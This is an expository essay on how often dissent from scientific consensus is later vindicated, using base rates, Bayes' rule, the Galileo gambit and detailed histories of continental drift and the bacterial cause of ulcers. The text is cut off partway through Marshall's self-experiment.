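# How often dissent from scientific consensus turns out to be right

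## What counts as consensus, dissent and vindication

Scientific dissent is the rejection of a conclusion that nearly all the specialists in a field accept. Some dissenters later won their field over. Alfred Wegener argued that the continents move, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes many ulcers, and textbooks now teach both. Many more dissenters were wrong, and few of them are still well known. So when a capable person says that a whole field is mistaken, we have to ask how likely that person is to be right.

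Most people cannot settle a scientific dispute by examining the evidence themselves. The psychologists Browne and Kavanagh, writing about attacks on COVID-19 vaccines in *You're probably not Galileo*, point out that a month of reading does not replace a career in virology. A layperson has to decide which experts to trust and how far. Browne and Kavanagh add that any large field contains a few genuine experts who disagree with the rest, so finding one is weak evidence that something is wrong. Past disputes may show how often such dissenters have turned out to be right, but small changes in the definitions of consensus, dissent and vindication change the answer a lot.

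### Consensus

A consensus is agreement on a claim by nearly all the specialists who work on the question. People also use the word more loosely. Landrum and Slater, writing on how to tell the public about scientific agreement, ask whether it means a majority of some voting body of experts, nearly all of them, or a certain result in a poll. Medical panels often use a fairly low threshold. *Prevention and Treatment of Surgical Site Infections in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a set of Italian recommendations from 2026, required 80% of its panel to agree to approve a statement, and *Treatment of pediatric flatfoot*, from the same year, required 75%. A surgeon who disagrees with 80% of a panel holds a minority opinion, which is much more ordinary than opposing nearly all specialists.

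"Nearly all" cannot mean everyone, because some scientists won't agree even with a settled claim. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers and colleagues (2024) asked scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed. The rest may include some who chose "neutral" to avoid answering, some who think nothing in science is beyond doubt, and some who like to disagree. One explained that the virus triggered the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses helped to cause it. Vickers and colleagues suggest using the result as a baseline, so that a survey on another subject with the same wording would not need more than about 93% agreement to show a solid consensus. Surveys on human-caused global warming have found agreement of 97% or more,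 but with different wording.

Only about a third of the scientists invited to take part in the baseline survey did so, and those who didn't may think differently. The respondents also came from across science. That seems to have mattered little for such a famous claim (93.5% of the physicists agreed), but on an obscure question only specialists' opinions would count for much. Agreement can also vary by place. At Argentina's national research council, 78% agreed, and geologists in the United States and Britain once dismissed continental drift more readily than their South African colleagues did.

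### Dissent and its neighbours

Dissent is a specific public claim that a scientific consensus is false, made by someone who knows of the consensus. Many famous scientific quarrels have no consensus to oppose. In 2025 the journal *Nature* asked physicists how they interpret quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the smallest scales, and found wide disagreement (Gibney, *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, 2025). The most popular answer, the Copenhagen interpretation, drew 36% of more than 1,100 respondents, according to The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree What It Means* (2025). Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that almost half of the experimenters chose it, compared with 33% of the theorists. A physicist who rejects the Copenhagen interpretation is therefore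 taking a side in an open dispute, not dissenting. But all sides accept the theory's predictions, so a physicist who claimed those were wrong would be a dissenter.

A new claim that contradicts nobody is not dissent, even though it too begins with one supporter. A zoologist who describes an unknown beetle is briefly the only person who believes in it, but no colleague objects. Hook, an emeritus professor of public health at Berkeley, writes in his essay *Scientific Dissent* that every claim starts out as a "minority view". It may then win acceptance at once or pass unchallenged, win acceptance slowly, attract no interest, be rejected, or remain in dispute.

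Ignored claims cause the most trouble in histories of science, because later generations easily mistake neglect for opposition. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that Enrico Fermi, who thought he had made new elements heavier than uranium, might have split the nucleus instead. She was right, and Hook describes her suggestion as ignored. Oswald Avery's case is harder to classify. In 1944 he and his collaborators reported that DNA carried inherited traits from one bacterium to another, when most biologists expected genes to be made of protein. Other microbiologists soon reproduced the result. Some protein chemists objected that traces of protein might have contaminated the extract. Most geneticists, who worked on higher organisms and had no training in biochemistry, neither accepted nor rejected the finding, because they could do little with it. Whether Avery belongs on a list of dissenters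 depends on which of these groups the compiler treats as his field.

### Vindication

A dissenter is vindicated when the specialists later accept the central claim they had opposed. The definition covers only the central claim because hardly any dissenter is right about everything. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that species change over time, against the belief that they are fixed. He also held that offspring inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life. Biologists later accepted that species change but rejected that mechanism of inheritance. If his contemporaries chiefly opposed the claim that species change, he counts as vindicated, but only in part.

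Some dissenters reached a true conclusion by a bad argument. Galileo thought the tides proved that the Earth moves, because he believed its motion caused them. He was wrong about the tides, and astronomers accepted the Earth's motion on other grounds. A tally of correct conclusions would still include him. That is the right tally for deciding whether to believe a claim, but a poor one for deciding whether to trust the same person's reasoning next time.

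Whether dissent counts as vindicated also depends on when someone judges it. Hook recounts that Darwin's theory of natural selection won early enthusiasm, met wide scepticism among biologists around 1900, and gained broad acceptance only after biologists had combined it with genetics. A historian judging the theory in 1900 might well have called it a failure. Dissent fails when tests show that its central claim is false, or when its supporters abandon it for lack of support. An unresolved dispute counts as neither a vindication nor a failure. Acceptance is also only a proxy for truth. Lists of vindicated dissenters omit anyone whose field wrongly dismissed them and never noticed, so any count will be somewhat too low, and nobody can tell from the count itself by how much.

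### Three frequencies that people confuse

"How often are the experts wrong?" can mean how often a consensus is false, how often a given dissenter is right, or how often a discovery that everyone now accepts first met resistance. Each is a share of a different total, and the answers can differ enormously. The following table uses invented numbers for a century of important new claims in an imaginary field.

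| New claims | Later accepted | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted a consensus | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |
| Contradicted no consensus | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 4,050 | 4,100 |

Of the 50 discoveries that the field eventually accepted, 40, or 80%, had contradicted a consensus. The 40 people who made them were only 1% of the 4,000 who contradicted a consensus. Biographies of great scientists cover only accepted claims, so a reader who knows the field through them won't have heard of the 3,960 dissenters who were wrong.

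Calculating the share of consensuses that were false also requires the total number the field held. If it held 2,000, and 40 successful dissenters each overturned a different one, at least 2% were false, since some false ones may still stand. This share may differ widely from the dissenters' success rate, because dissenters concentrate on certain subjects and contradict one another. If the accepted cause of a disease is wrong and a hundred people each propose a different single cause, the consensus is false, but at least 99 of the proposals are also wrong.

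### From a base rate to a particular case

The 1% is a base rate, meaning the share of cases in a group that have a given outcome, before considering the details of any one case. The group is called the reference class, and the choice of it can matter more than any later step. The writer Michael Shermer has said that for every Galileo there are a thousand, or ten thousand, unknowns whose ideas failed. The surgeon David Gorski, writing as Orac, quotes that passage with approval in his post *The Galileo Gambit*. Shermer's number is a figure of speech, not a count, and its reference class seems to be everyone who has ever had a theory. Specialists who publish against the consensus of their own field form a much smaller class, and their success rate could be far higher. No single class is the true one for a given person. A narrow class resembles the case better but contains fewer examples, so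 its rate is less certain.

What is known about the particular case then shifts the base rate. The useful facts are markers: features, visible before the dispute was over, that are more common in vindicated dissent than in failed dissent. The likelihood ratio measures how much a marker is worth. It is the number of times more often the marker occurs among vindicated dissenters than among failed ones. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such updating, is simplest when stated in odds, meaning the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

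odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the imaginary field the odds before are 40 to 3,960, or 1 to 99. Suppose that an independent laboratory had repeated the key result for 20 of the 40 vindicated dissenters and for 198 of the 3,960 failures. That is 50% against 5%, a likelihood ratio of 10. For a new dissenter with such a replication the arithmetic is:

1/99 × 10 = 10/99, a probability of about 9%

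The table gives the same answer, since 20 of the 218 dissenters with a replication were right. This strong marker makes a dissenter nine times as likely to be right, but the dissenter is still probably wrong. Reaching even odds from this base rate would take a likelihood ratio of 99.

A second marker can multiply the odds again at its full value only if it is independent of the first among vindicated dissents and, separately, among failed ones. A result that other laboratories have repeated is more likely to appear in a leading journal, so counting both replication and journal placement at full value counts much of the same evidence twice. Taking the base rate from credentialed specialists and then raising the odds because the dissenter is one also counts the same evidence twice.

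### The Galileo gambit

Dissenters often offer their own rejection as the marker. They rejected Galileo, the argument runs, and they reject me, so I am right. Critics know this as the Galileo gambit. Finocchiaro (2015), in *The Argument Form “Appeal to Galileo”*, builds on work by the French scholar Marianne Doury, who studied about thirty French television debates on astrology, homeopathy and similar subjects and found the comparison everywhere. On her analysis, critics object to an argument of roughly this form:

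1. If a claim belongs to a coming scientific revolution, today's scientists will reject it.
2. Today's scientists reject this claim.
3. Therefore this claim belongs to a coming scientific revolution.

Both premises can be true, but step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Under the first premise, revolutionary ideas are rejected, while the conclusion would follow only if rejected ideas were revolutionary. This error is called affirming the consequent. Fallacy Files' *Affirming the Consequent* illustrates it with the sentence "if today is Tuesday then this must be Belgium". A traveller in Belgium who accepts that sentence still cannot conclude that it is Tuesday. In the imaginary field, 80% of accepted discoveries met resistance, but a resisted claim has only a 1% chance of being right, and the gambit substitutes the first figure for the second. Bayes' rule reveals the same error. A field at first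 rejects all its dissenters' claims, including those later vindicated, so rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds that a claim is right.

Finocchiaro doubts that many people who invoke Galileo argue from unpopularity alone. He writes that they are drawing an analogy and usually claim other similarities too. For example, they may say that their critics have unscientific motives or refuse to look at the evidence. The proper reply is then to examine the analogy. He is probably right about what people mean, but the other similarities help their case only if they are real and don't apply equally well to dissenters who turned out to be wrong. Defenders of cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy in a tabletop apparatus, could claim most of them too.

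Both those who invoke Galileo and their critics tend to oversimplify the analogy. Orac calls him a poor example because the Church, not his fellow scientists, persecuted him. In Finocchiaro's more careful account, some of Galileo's opponents were powerful churchmen who knew little astronomy, while others were scientists whose own work led them to defend the older system. Finocchiaro considers the scientists' opposition legitimate, even though they were wrong. Galileo had also worked out an alternative to the view he rejected, which many who invoke him have not done.

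In a more modest version of the appeal, the dissenter asks only that critics suspend judgement until further research settles the matter. The logical objection does not apply to this version, which leaves the question of who deserves a hearing. Nolan, in Scientific American's *Dissent in Science Is Essential--up to a Point*, complains that some dissenters rely on their right to dissent rather than the validity of their opinions. A plea for a hearing can persuade experienced people. In 1988 *Nature* published, against referees' advice, a paper by the immunologist Jacques Benveniste and his colleagues, who reported that an antibody solution still acted on blood cells after they had diluted it until no molecule of the antibody should have remained. John Maddox, the editor, later wrote that he should have been more cautious when Benveniste telephoned to accuse the journal of suppressing a great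 discovery, and recalled that Benveniste had at some point compared himself to Galileo. Maddox had made publication conditional on a visit to the laboratory. When his team went there in July and concealed from the experimenters which samples were which, the effect disappeared.

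## Continental drift and its fifty years of rejection

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Most American geologists rejected the idea for half a century and then accepted it within a few years. Unlike Galileo, Wegener faced opposition only from other scientists, so his case is a closer precedent for a modern dissenter.

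### What geologists believed in 1912

Nineteenth-century geologists mostly thought that the Earth had begun as a hot ball and shrunk as it cooled. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes two versions of this contraction theory. Eduard Suess, in Vienna, compared mountains to the wrinkles on a drying apple. He thought that parts of the crust had collapsed to form the ocean floors, that later collapses had turned land into sea, and that old sea floor had become land. This explained why sea fossils turn up inland, and why India, Africa and South America share fossils, since all three had belonged to a continent he called Gondwanaland, parts of which had sunk. James Dwight Dana, in the United States, held that the continents and oceans had formed early and stayed where they were, a view geologists called permanence.

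Scientists who believed the continents had never moved had to explain how the same land animals came to live on both sides of an ocean. Their usual answer was that the animals had crossed a land bridge that later sank. They proposed many such bridges, and Pellegrini (2019) notes in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* that some had names, such as Archhelenis, which was supposed to have joined Africa to Brazil.

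All of these ideas were in trouble by the time Wegener published. Geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians had found that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of kilometres. A shrinking Earth could hardly explain that, because its radius would have to shrink by almost 50 kilometres to shorten its circumference by 300, and the Alps are one range among many. Wegener (1922) added that a globe shrinking all the way round would not concentrate all the shortening in one place. Physicists had also discovered that radioactive elements in rocks give off heat, so nobody could simply assume that the Earth was cooling and shrinking.

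Measurements of gravity further weakened the case for sunken land bridges. They showed that the extra mass of a mountain range is matched by a shortage of mass beneath it, so the range must be floating on denser rock, much as an iceberg floats in water. Under this principle, called isostasy, neither a continent nor a land bridge made of continental rock can sink to the ocean floor, because it is lighter than the rock it would have to sink into. Ocean Science History's *The Origin of Oceans* (2016) also points out that land bridges would have displaced great volumes of water as they rose and sank, but the rocks hold no record of the floods.

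The theory that continents and ocean basins were permanent fitted isostasy rather well, but it did not explain the fossils shared by South America and Africa. Geologists had good evidence that animals had once walked between the two continents, but also that no land between them could have sunk. Wegener accounted for both by proposing that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart.

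### Wegener's evidence

Wegener first noticed the fit of the Atlantic coasts in 1910, but he put aside the idea that the continents had moved because he didn't think it possible. The corner of Brazil at Cape San Roque matches the bend in the African coast near Cameroon, and south of there, he wrote, every projection on one side has a bay of the same shape on the other. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, reprints much of what Wegener and his critics wrote, and openly sides with Wegener. A matching outline is weak evidence on its own. One of the critics, Chester Longwell of Yale, showed that Australia fits quite well into the Arabian Sea, where the rocks give no sign that it ever lay.

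Wegener began to take continental drift seriously because of fossils. In the autumn of 1911 he came across a collection of references to them by accident, and learned that specialists already believed Brazil and Africa had once been connected. South America and Africa share fossils such as the plant *Glossopteris* and the reptile *Mesosaurus*. But animals could have crossed a land bridge just as easily as an undivided continent, as the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, who became drift's most energetic defender, acknowledged. The fossils were about equally likely under either theory, so they were little reason to prefer drift to land bridges.

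Matching rocks on either side of the Atlantic were harder to dismiss. A belt of folded mountains crosses the southern tip of Africa, and the geologist Keidel had shown that the hills south of Buenos Aires have the same structure and history. Wegener wrote in 1915 that if the continents had always stood where they are now, a mountain chain 6,700 kilometres long must have sunk between them. He compared such matches to lines of print that continue across the pieces of a torn newspaper. The British geologist Philip Lake objected that the African folds turn north before they reach the west coast, and he found Wegener's explanation of the turn unconvincing.

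Wegener's best evidence came from ancient ice. Around 300 million years ago, glaciers left boulder beds and scratched rock in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. On a modern map these traces are scattered over almost half the globe, some in the tropics. In India the ice carried boulders as far as 750 miles north, away from the equator. Arthur Coleman, a Canadian authority on glaciers, pointed out that an ice sheet on low ground spreads in all directions. If the Indian sheet had reached as far south as it did north, it would have ended at the equator. In 1921 du Toit put the southern continents together as Wegener proposed, and all the glaciated areas fell within one polar region south of the 45th parallel. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* reports that this explanation impressed even Wegener's critics.

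American geologists had reported glacial deposits of similar age in places that Wegener's map put in the tropics, which was a problem for his theory. He replied that nobody really knew whether those deposits were glacial, which probably sounded like an excuse. Geologists have since assigned one of them, near Boston, to a much earlier period.

### What Wegener got wrong

Wegener proposed that two forces moved the continents. The Earth's spin makes its radius 21 kilometres longer at the equator than at the poles, and he thought the spin would also drive the high-standing continents towards the equator. The Moon raises a slight tide in solid rock, and he thought the drag of this tide would pull the continents westward. Both forces exist, but they are tiny. According to Krill, tidal drag lengthens the day by about one second every 50,000 years. In 1924 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys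 correctly argued that neither force could move a continent, and he convinced most geologists.

Even with a stronger force, the continents would have had to push through the ocean floor. Wegener explained the Andes as the front edge of America, crumpled against the stiff Pacific floor. But a floor too weak to stop a continent could hardly have crumpled its edge. Longwell complained that Wegener's weak ocean floor took no account of how mountains are built, and William Bowie of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey asked how such a floor could hold up its own ridges or produce violent earthquakes.

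Wegener's rates of drift were also far too high. In 1912 he predicted that Greenland and Europe were separating by about two metres a year, and Krill puts the rate implied by his later books at hundreds of metres a year. The true figure is roughly two centimetres a year, so even the lower prediction was about a hundred times too fast. The mistake came from relying on expert opinion, because Wegener dated each separation using a tally of when twenty authorities thought each land bridge had sunk. This worked well for the South Atlantic, but the authorities disagreed about the North Atlantic. Many thought its land bridge had lasted until the recent ice ages, so Wegener dated the ocean's opening to then too. An international campaign to measure longitudes between 1925 and 1933 found no significant movement, but its instruments could not have detected a few centimetres a year.

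In some ways Wegener was closer to the truth in 1912 than in his later books. In his first papers he suggested that currents inside the Earth might be moving the continents, and he described the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, an undersea mountain range, as the place where the sea floor keeps tearing open and hot material wells up. By 1915 he had dropped that account of the ridge because expeditions had collected rocks there that looked continental. He left out the currents until his last edition, in 1929, where he admitted that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared."

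### Allies in Europe and the south

Some of the reaction was abusive. Discover's *Continental Drift* quotes William Berryman Scott, president of the American Philosophical Society, who called the theory "utter, damned rot", and an Austrian climatologist who wrote of "delirious ravings". Wegener was not the first to suggest the idea. The American Frank Taylor had proposed in 1910 that continents move, and the geographer Abraham Ortelius had suggested in 1596 that earthquakes and floods tore America away from Europe and Africa.

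European geologists were generally more receptive than Americans. Those who worked in the Alps had already accepted that great sheets of rock had slid sideways over one another, so the idea of moving continents shocked them less. By 1926 Wegener's book was available in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Swedish. John Evans, president of the Geological Society of London, wrote the introduction to the English edition even though he disagreed with parts of it. The British were less receptive on the whole, and at a South African meeting in 1923 most of the geologists who spoke suspended judgement.

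Du Toit spent five months in South America looking for more evidence, comparing its rocks with the ones he knew at home. The Harvard geologist Reginald Daly helped him get a grant for the trip from the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Charles Schuchert of Yale, who reviewed du Toit's 1927 book harshly, counted 51 resemblances in it. Schuchert conceded that quite a number of them would survive any rebuttal, but he thought land bridges could account for them.

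Arthur Holmes, in Britain, worked out a better mechanism. He argued that the rock beneath the continents could flow without being liquid. It could be rigid during the seconds of shaking in an earthquake and still creep under a steady push lasting millions of years. Radioactive heat would make warm rock rise beneath the mid-ocean ridges, spread sideways, and sink at the deep ocean trenches, carrying the continents along. Oreskes writes that many geologists thought he had found the cause of drift. The Irish physicist and geologist John Joly proposed instead that radioactive heat built up until it melted the layer under the continents, allowing weak forces to move them until the layer solidified again.

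Wegener opposed a consensus in the United States, where geologists almost unanimously rejected his theory, but geologists worldwide were never close to unanimous against him.

### The New York symposium of 1926

The most famous episode took place in New York on the evening of 15 November 1926, at a symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, a Dutch geologist and oil executive, had organized it hoping that his American colleagues would try working with the theory. NASA Earth Observatory describes Wegener sitting through insults and quietly smoking his pipe. According to Krill, Wegener was not there and never visited North America, and the pipe is an embellishment that one historian added and others copied. Krill found no record of who attended or what they said.

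The book of the symposium, published in March 1928, is better evidence of what people thought. It has papers by fourteen authors, including several Europeans who probably weren't at the meeting. About half of them argued against Wegener. Schuchert calculated that closing the Atlantic as Wegener did would open a gap of 1,200 miles between Central and South America. He also said the fossil animals on the two sides shared about 5% of their species, when those on a single continent should share 50% to 75%. Yet he granted that the continents appeared to have moved horizontally by some unknown amount. Joseph Singewald of Johns Hopkins University was not wholly convinced by Wegener's reasoning but thought the theory had "a great degree of probability".

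Historians have usually treated the symposium as the moment when American geologists turned against drift. Newman disagrees in *American Intransigence* (1995), arguing that Americans had discussed drift widely before 1926, that the meeting mattered little compared with the 1928 book, and that the final blow came in 1932. That year Schuchert and Bailey Willis of Stanford published coordinated articles replacing the old, broad land bridges with narrow isthmuses like Panama, which had risen and later subsided. This meant that far less rock had to sink. Oreskes calls the proposal "patently ad hoc", since the only evidence for the isthmuses was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but American geologists widely accepted it. Newman's date seems better, because the book had left the question of drift partly open and the isthmuses gave doubters a reason to drop it.

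### Why American geologists rejected drift

Textbooks usually say that geologists rejected continental drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents, according to *The shifting fortunes of drift* (Times Higher Education, 2000). In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes (1999) argues that the real problem was a conflict with the way American geologists worked. They debated possible mechanisms at length, and the mechanism Holmes proposed did little to soften their hostility.

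American geologists objected partly to Wegener's method. They believed in considering several working hypotheses at once and weighing each against the observations. Wegener seemed to them to have picked his theory first and looked for support afterwards, which they considered bad science and even autocratic.

American geologists also favoured John Henry Pratt's version of isostasy, in which high ground stands high because its rock is less dense, over George Airy's, in which it stands high because the crust there is thicker. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie had used Pratt's version to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States with great precision. Moving continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which contradicted Pratt's version, so the Americans kept his version and rejected drift.

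Oreskes's remaining reason for the rejection is that geologists habitually inferred past conditions from present ones. A geologist who found fossils of tropical animals concluded that the rock had formed in a tropical climate zone. If the continents and oceans had changed position, a continent in the tropics might not have had tropical animals, and such inferences would be unreliable.

The critics' writings from the time support much of this. Rollin Chamberlin of Chicago complained that geologists would have to forget seventy years of learning and start again. Longwell said openly that geologists were testing drift with "exceptional severity" because accepting it meant giving up long-held theories. But the complaint about method also came from Britain, where Lake accused Wegener of advocating a cause instead of seeking the truth.

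Oreskes goes further and calls the textbook explanation false, which seems too strong. Van der Gracht, who supported Wegener, called the lack of a mechanism the most serious objection to drift. At the time of the New York meeting, Holmes had not yet published his theory of convection currents, and the forces others had proposed were clearly inadequate. But the missing mechanism cannot have been the whole reason geologists rejected drift. As van der Gracht pointed out, they had come to accept that sheets of rock in the Alps had slid, without knowing what had pushed them.

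Krill puts more of the blame on individuals, especially Schuchert. In 1915 Schuchert's textbook had a map with arrows showing that ancient ice in India and Australia flowed north. The 1924 edition omitted the arrows, after du Toit had used drift to explain their directions. Schuchert's review of du Toit's book also cut off a quotation mid-sentence, so that du Toit appeared to dismiss fossil evidence for no reason. Krill prints the originals, which show the omissions, but only infers that Schuchert meant to keep students away from drift.

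### The evidence that changed minds

Interest in continental drift revived in the 1950s through the study of magnetism in rocks. When lava cools, its iron minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and keep that direction once the rock has set. The field is horizontal at the equator and nearly vertical at the poles, so the angle in an old rock shows roughly how far from the equator it formed. British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found that old rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles, which meant that either the poles or the continents had moved.

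Comparing rocks from different continents could settle whether the poles or the continents had moved. If the poles alone had moved, the magnetism in rocks of the same age would point to the same pole on every continent. By the late 1950s, comparisons that included India and Australia supported the idea that the continents had moved.

In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea of currents. He proposed that hot rock rises at the mid-ocean ridges and forms new sea floor, which spreads out on both sides and eventually sinks at the trenches. His colleague Robert Dietz named the process sea-floor spreading. The idea removed one of the most serious objections to Wegener, since a continent that travels with the sea floor does not have to plough through it.

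Sea-floor spreading also led to a prediction that could easily have failed. Geophysicists had shown that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so that north becomes south. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, combined the two ideas. If new floor forms at a ridge and moves away while the field keeps reversing, the floor should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, and the stripes on one side of the ridge should mirror those on the other. The widths should follow as well:

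width of stripe = speed of spreading × time between reversals

If the sea floor moves away from the ridge at 2 centimetres a year, a million years without a reversal should leave a stripe 20 kilometres wide on each side, and half a million years should leave one half as wide. The US Office of Naval Research had been paying for surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War, for military purposes, so scientists had plenty of magnetic data to check, and by 1966 they had confirmed the prediction. If the sea floor had always been there, there was no reason to expect mirror-image stripes, especially ones of the right widths. In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan showed that the crust moves as a set of rigid plates on a sphere, and the theory became known as plate tectonics.

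Some experts never accepted continental drift. Jeffreys was still complaining in 1969 of "biased propaganda in favour of continental drift", and in 1972 Paul Wesson published a list of 74 objections. Pellegrini argues from such cases that evidence alone did not end the dispute, and that geologists were also moving from a general view of the Earth as basically fixed to one in which it changes. He cites a survey of American geologists in which 22% accepted drift before 1961 and about 87% by 1977. Recent converts in that survey knew the new research no better than the remaining opponents, so many of them had presumably followed their colleagues. But those who knew the research well had accepted drift before 1970, so the evidence seems to have persuaded the people who read it, and others followed later.

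### What was vindicated, and whether the doubters were reasonable

Wegener was right that the continents have moved great distances sideways, and that the southern ones once lay together. Geologists opposed him chiefly on that claim, so he counts as vindicated. He was wrong about what moved the continents, how fast they moved, and when the North Atlantic opened, and he wrongly believed that they pushed through the ocean floor. Holmes came much closer on the cause, but his conveyor-belt model also needed changes, because geologists now think that the heavy slab of plate sinking at a trench does most of the pulling.

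A geologist in 1926 had good reason to doubt the theory as Wegener presented it. The forces he proposed were too weak to move continents, and his date for the opening of the North Atlantic was plainly too recent. But the basic claim that the continents had moved was much better supported. It explained the glacial evidence and the matching mountains, while its main rival required land bridges to sink in a way that isostasy ruled out. Singewald thought drift was quite probably true but that Wegener had not proved it, which seems about right given the evidence at the time. Daly thought the question deserved a research grant.

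The doubters' position weakened after that. By the time Schuchert and Willis proposed their isthmuses in 1932, Holmes had published his idea of convection currents, and no one had answered most of du Toit's resemblances in detail. Rejecting drift by then meant preferring vanished isthmuses for which there was no independent evidence.

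## How the bacterial cause of ulcers was accepted

Doctors took about ten years to accept that a bacterium causes most peptic ulcers, compared with the roughly fifty years American geologists took to accept continental drift. Until the 1980s doctors blamed stomach acid for these sores, which form in the stomach or in the duodenum just below it. Then two doctors in Perth, Western Australia, the pathologist Robin Warren and a trainee named Barry Marshall, proposed the bacterial cause. By 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was recommending antibiotics. The profession never treated the two men as outcasts, and Marshall drank the bacteria without getting an ulcer. In the popular version of the story, they were outcasts until he gave himself an ulcer this way.

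### Why doctors believed in acid

For most of the twentieth century the rule was "no acid, no ulcer", as Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005) recall in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*. Doctors prescribed bed rest and bland food, and later antacids. Surgeons operated to reduce stomach acid.

The acid theory had good evidence behind it. People who made more acid were more likely to get ulcers, and the drugs cimetidine (Tagamet) and ranitidine (Zantac), which cut acid production, worked well. The physician Kimball Atwood, in *H. Pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* (Science-Based Medicine), puts the healing rate at more than 90% with acid-reducing treatment, against about 30% with a placebo.

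Ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs. Nobody knew why some people made too much acid, although there were guesses about genes and stress, as the philosopher of science Paul Thagard notes in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997). The relapses were consistent with the acid theory, since patients who still made too much acid could be expected to get more ulcers, but they left open the possibility of a further cause that the drugs didn't treat.

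Few doctors thought of bacteria, because most believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in for long.

### The biopsies that found nothing

Several researchers had seen bacteria in the stomach. The Italian anatomist Giulio Bizzozero described spiral ones in dogs in 1893. In 1940 two Americans, Freedberg and Baron, reported them in about 40% of the surgical samples of human stomach they examined. According to the reference book *Helicobacter pylori* (Mobley, Mendz and Hazell, 2001), some doctors who heard their report mentioned patients whose ulcers had cleared up during treatment for syphilis with metals such as bismuth and arsenic. Syphilis is also caused by a spiral bacterium.

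In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer reported finding no spiral bacteria in more than 1,000 samples of stomach lining, which he had taken with a suction tube guided blind. More than half the population must have carried the bacterium at the time, so a method capable of detecting it should have found it hundreds of times. Nobody knows for certain what went wrong. Mobley and colleagues guess in their book that Palmer's team did not use the right stain, or saw the organisms and discounted them. The large sample made the result look decisive, but taking more samples could not correct for a method that failed to detect the bacterium. Philosophers have since built computer models of how a misleading result like Palmer's can put a whole field off a true idea.

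Researchers kept reporting the bacteria after Palmer, but the reports had little effect. In the 1970s Steer and Colin-Jones, in England, found spiral bacteria in 80% of their gastric ulcer specimens. Their attempts to culture the bacteria produced only *Pseudomonas*, a different organism, because few people yet knew how to grow bacteria that need low oxygen levels. Pathologists published these reports for other pathologists, and most doctors who treated ulcers never heard of them.

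### Warren and Marshall's hundred patients

In June 1979 Warren noticed curved bacteria on a sample from an inflamed stomach. He asked for a silver stain, which showed them in large numbers. Over the next three years he collected 135 specimens and found that the bacteria usually went with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. The flexible fibre-optic endoscope, routine by then, gave him a great advantage over Palmer because it let doctors see the spot they were sampling.

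Marshall joined him in 1981 because he needed a research project for his training. He reviewed the records of 25 patients with the bacteria and found no consistent pattern of illness. The two men then planned a proper study of 100 patients who were due for endoscopy between April and June 1982. According to Thagard's companion paper, *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997), separate departments coded the questionnaires, endoscopy reports and laboratory results, and nobody knew the full results for any patient until the statistician had all the data. Marshall therefore could not have been biased, even unintentionally, towards seeing ulcers in infected patients.

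They also tried to grow the organism, but their first 34 attempts failed. The laboratory was treating the samples like throat swabs and throwing the plates away after 48 hours. Over the Easter weekend of 1982, the technicians were busy with an outbreak of resistant bacteria in the hospital and left the 35th culture alone for several days. When they came back, small transparent colonies had grown. The species was new to science and was eventually named *Helicobacter pylori*.

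Almost all the patients with the bacterium had gastritis. The bacterium was present in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers and in 18 of the 22 with gastric ulcers. The ulcer patients without it tended to be taking anti-inflammatory painkillers.

Thirteen is a small number, but luck was a poor explanation. Suppose that two-thirds of everyone who came for endoscopy carried the bacterium. The chance that 13 patients picked at random would all carry it is then:

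(2/3)^13 ≈ 0.005, or about 1 in 200

A much better objection was that the bacteria might simply thrive in a stomach that something else had already damaged. Marshall and Warren acknowledged in their paper that this kind of study could not prove cause and effect, but they believed the bacterium was probably involved in ulcers.

*The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's first observations as a pair of letters in June 1983 and their full study in June 1984. Some referees were negative about the full study, but the editor, Ian Munro, wrote to Marshall that he wanted to publish it and was looking for reviewers who would agree with him.

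### What Marshall's self-experiment showed

Koch's postulates, a traditional test for whether a microbe causes a disease, require researchers to find the microbe consistently in diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and then produce the disease with that culture. Marshall and Warren had completed the first two steps. Marshall attempted the third by trying to infect animals, including piglets, but failed.

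In July 1984 Marshall tested the bacterium on himself. A colleague first examined his stomach and found it free of the bacterium. Marshall then drank a culture of about a billion organisms. He felt well for five days, then had bad breath, morning nausea and repeated vomiting. On the tenth day a biopsy showed severe acute gastritis and large numbers of the bacteria. He took an antibiotic after two weeks, though by most accounts he was already recovering.

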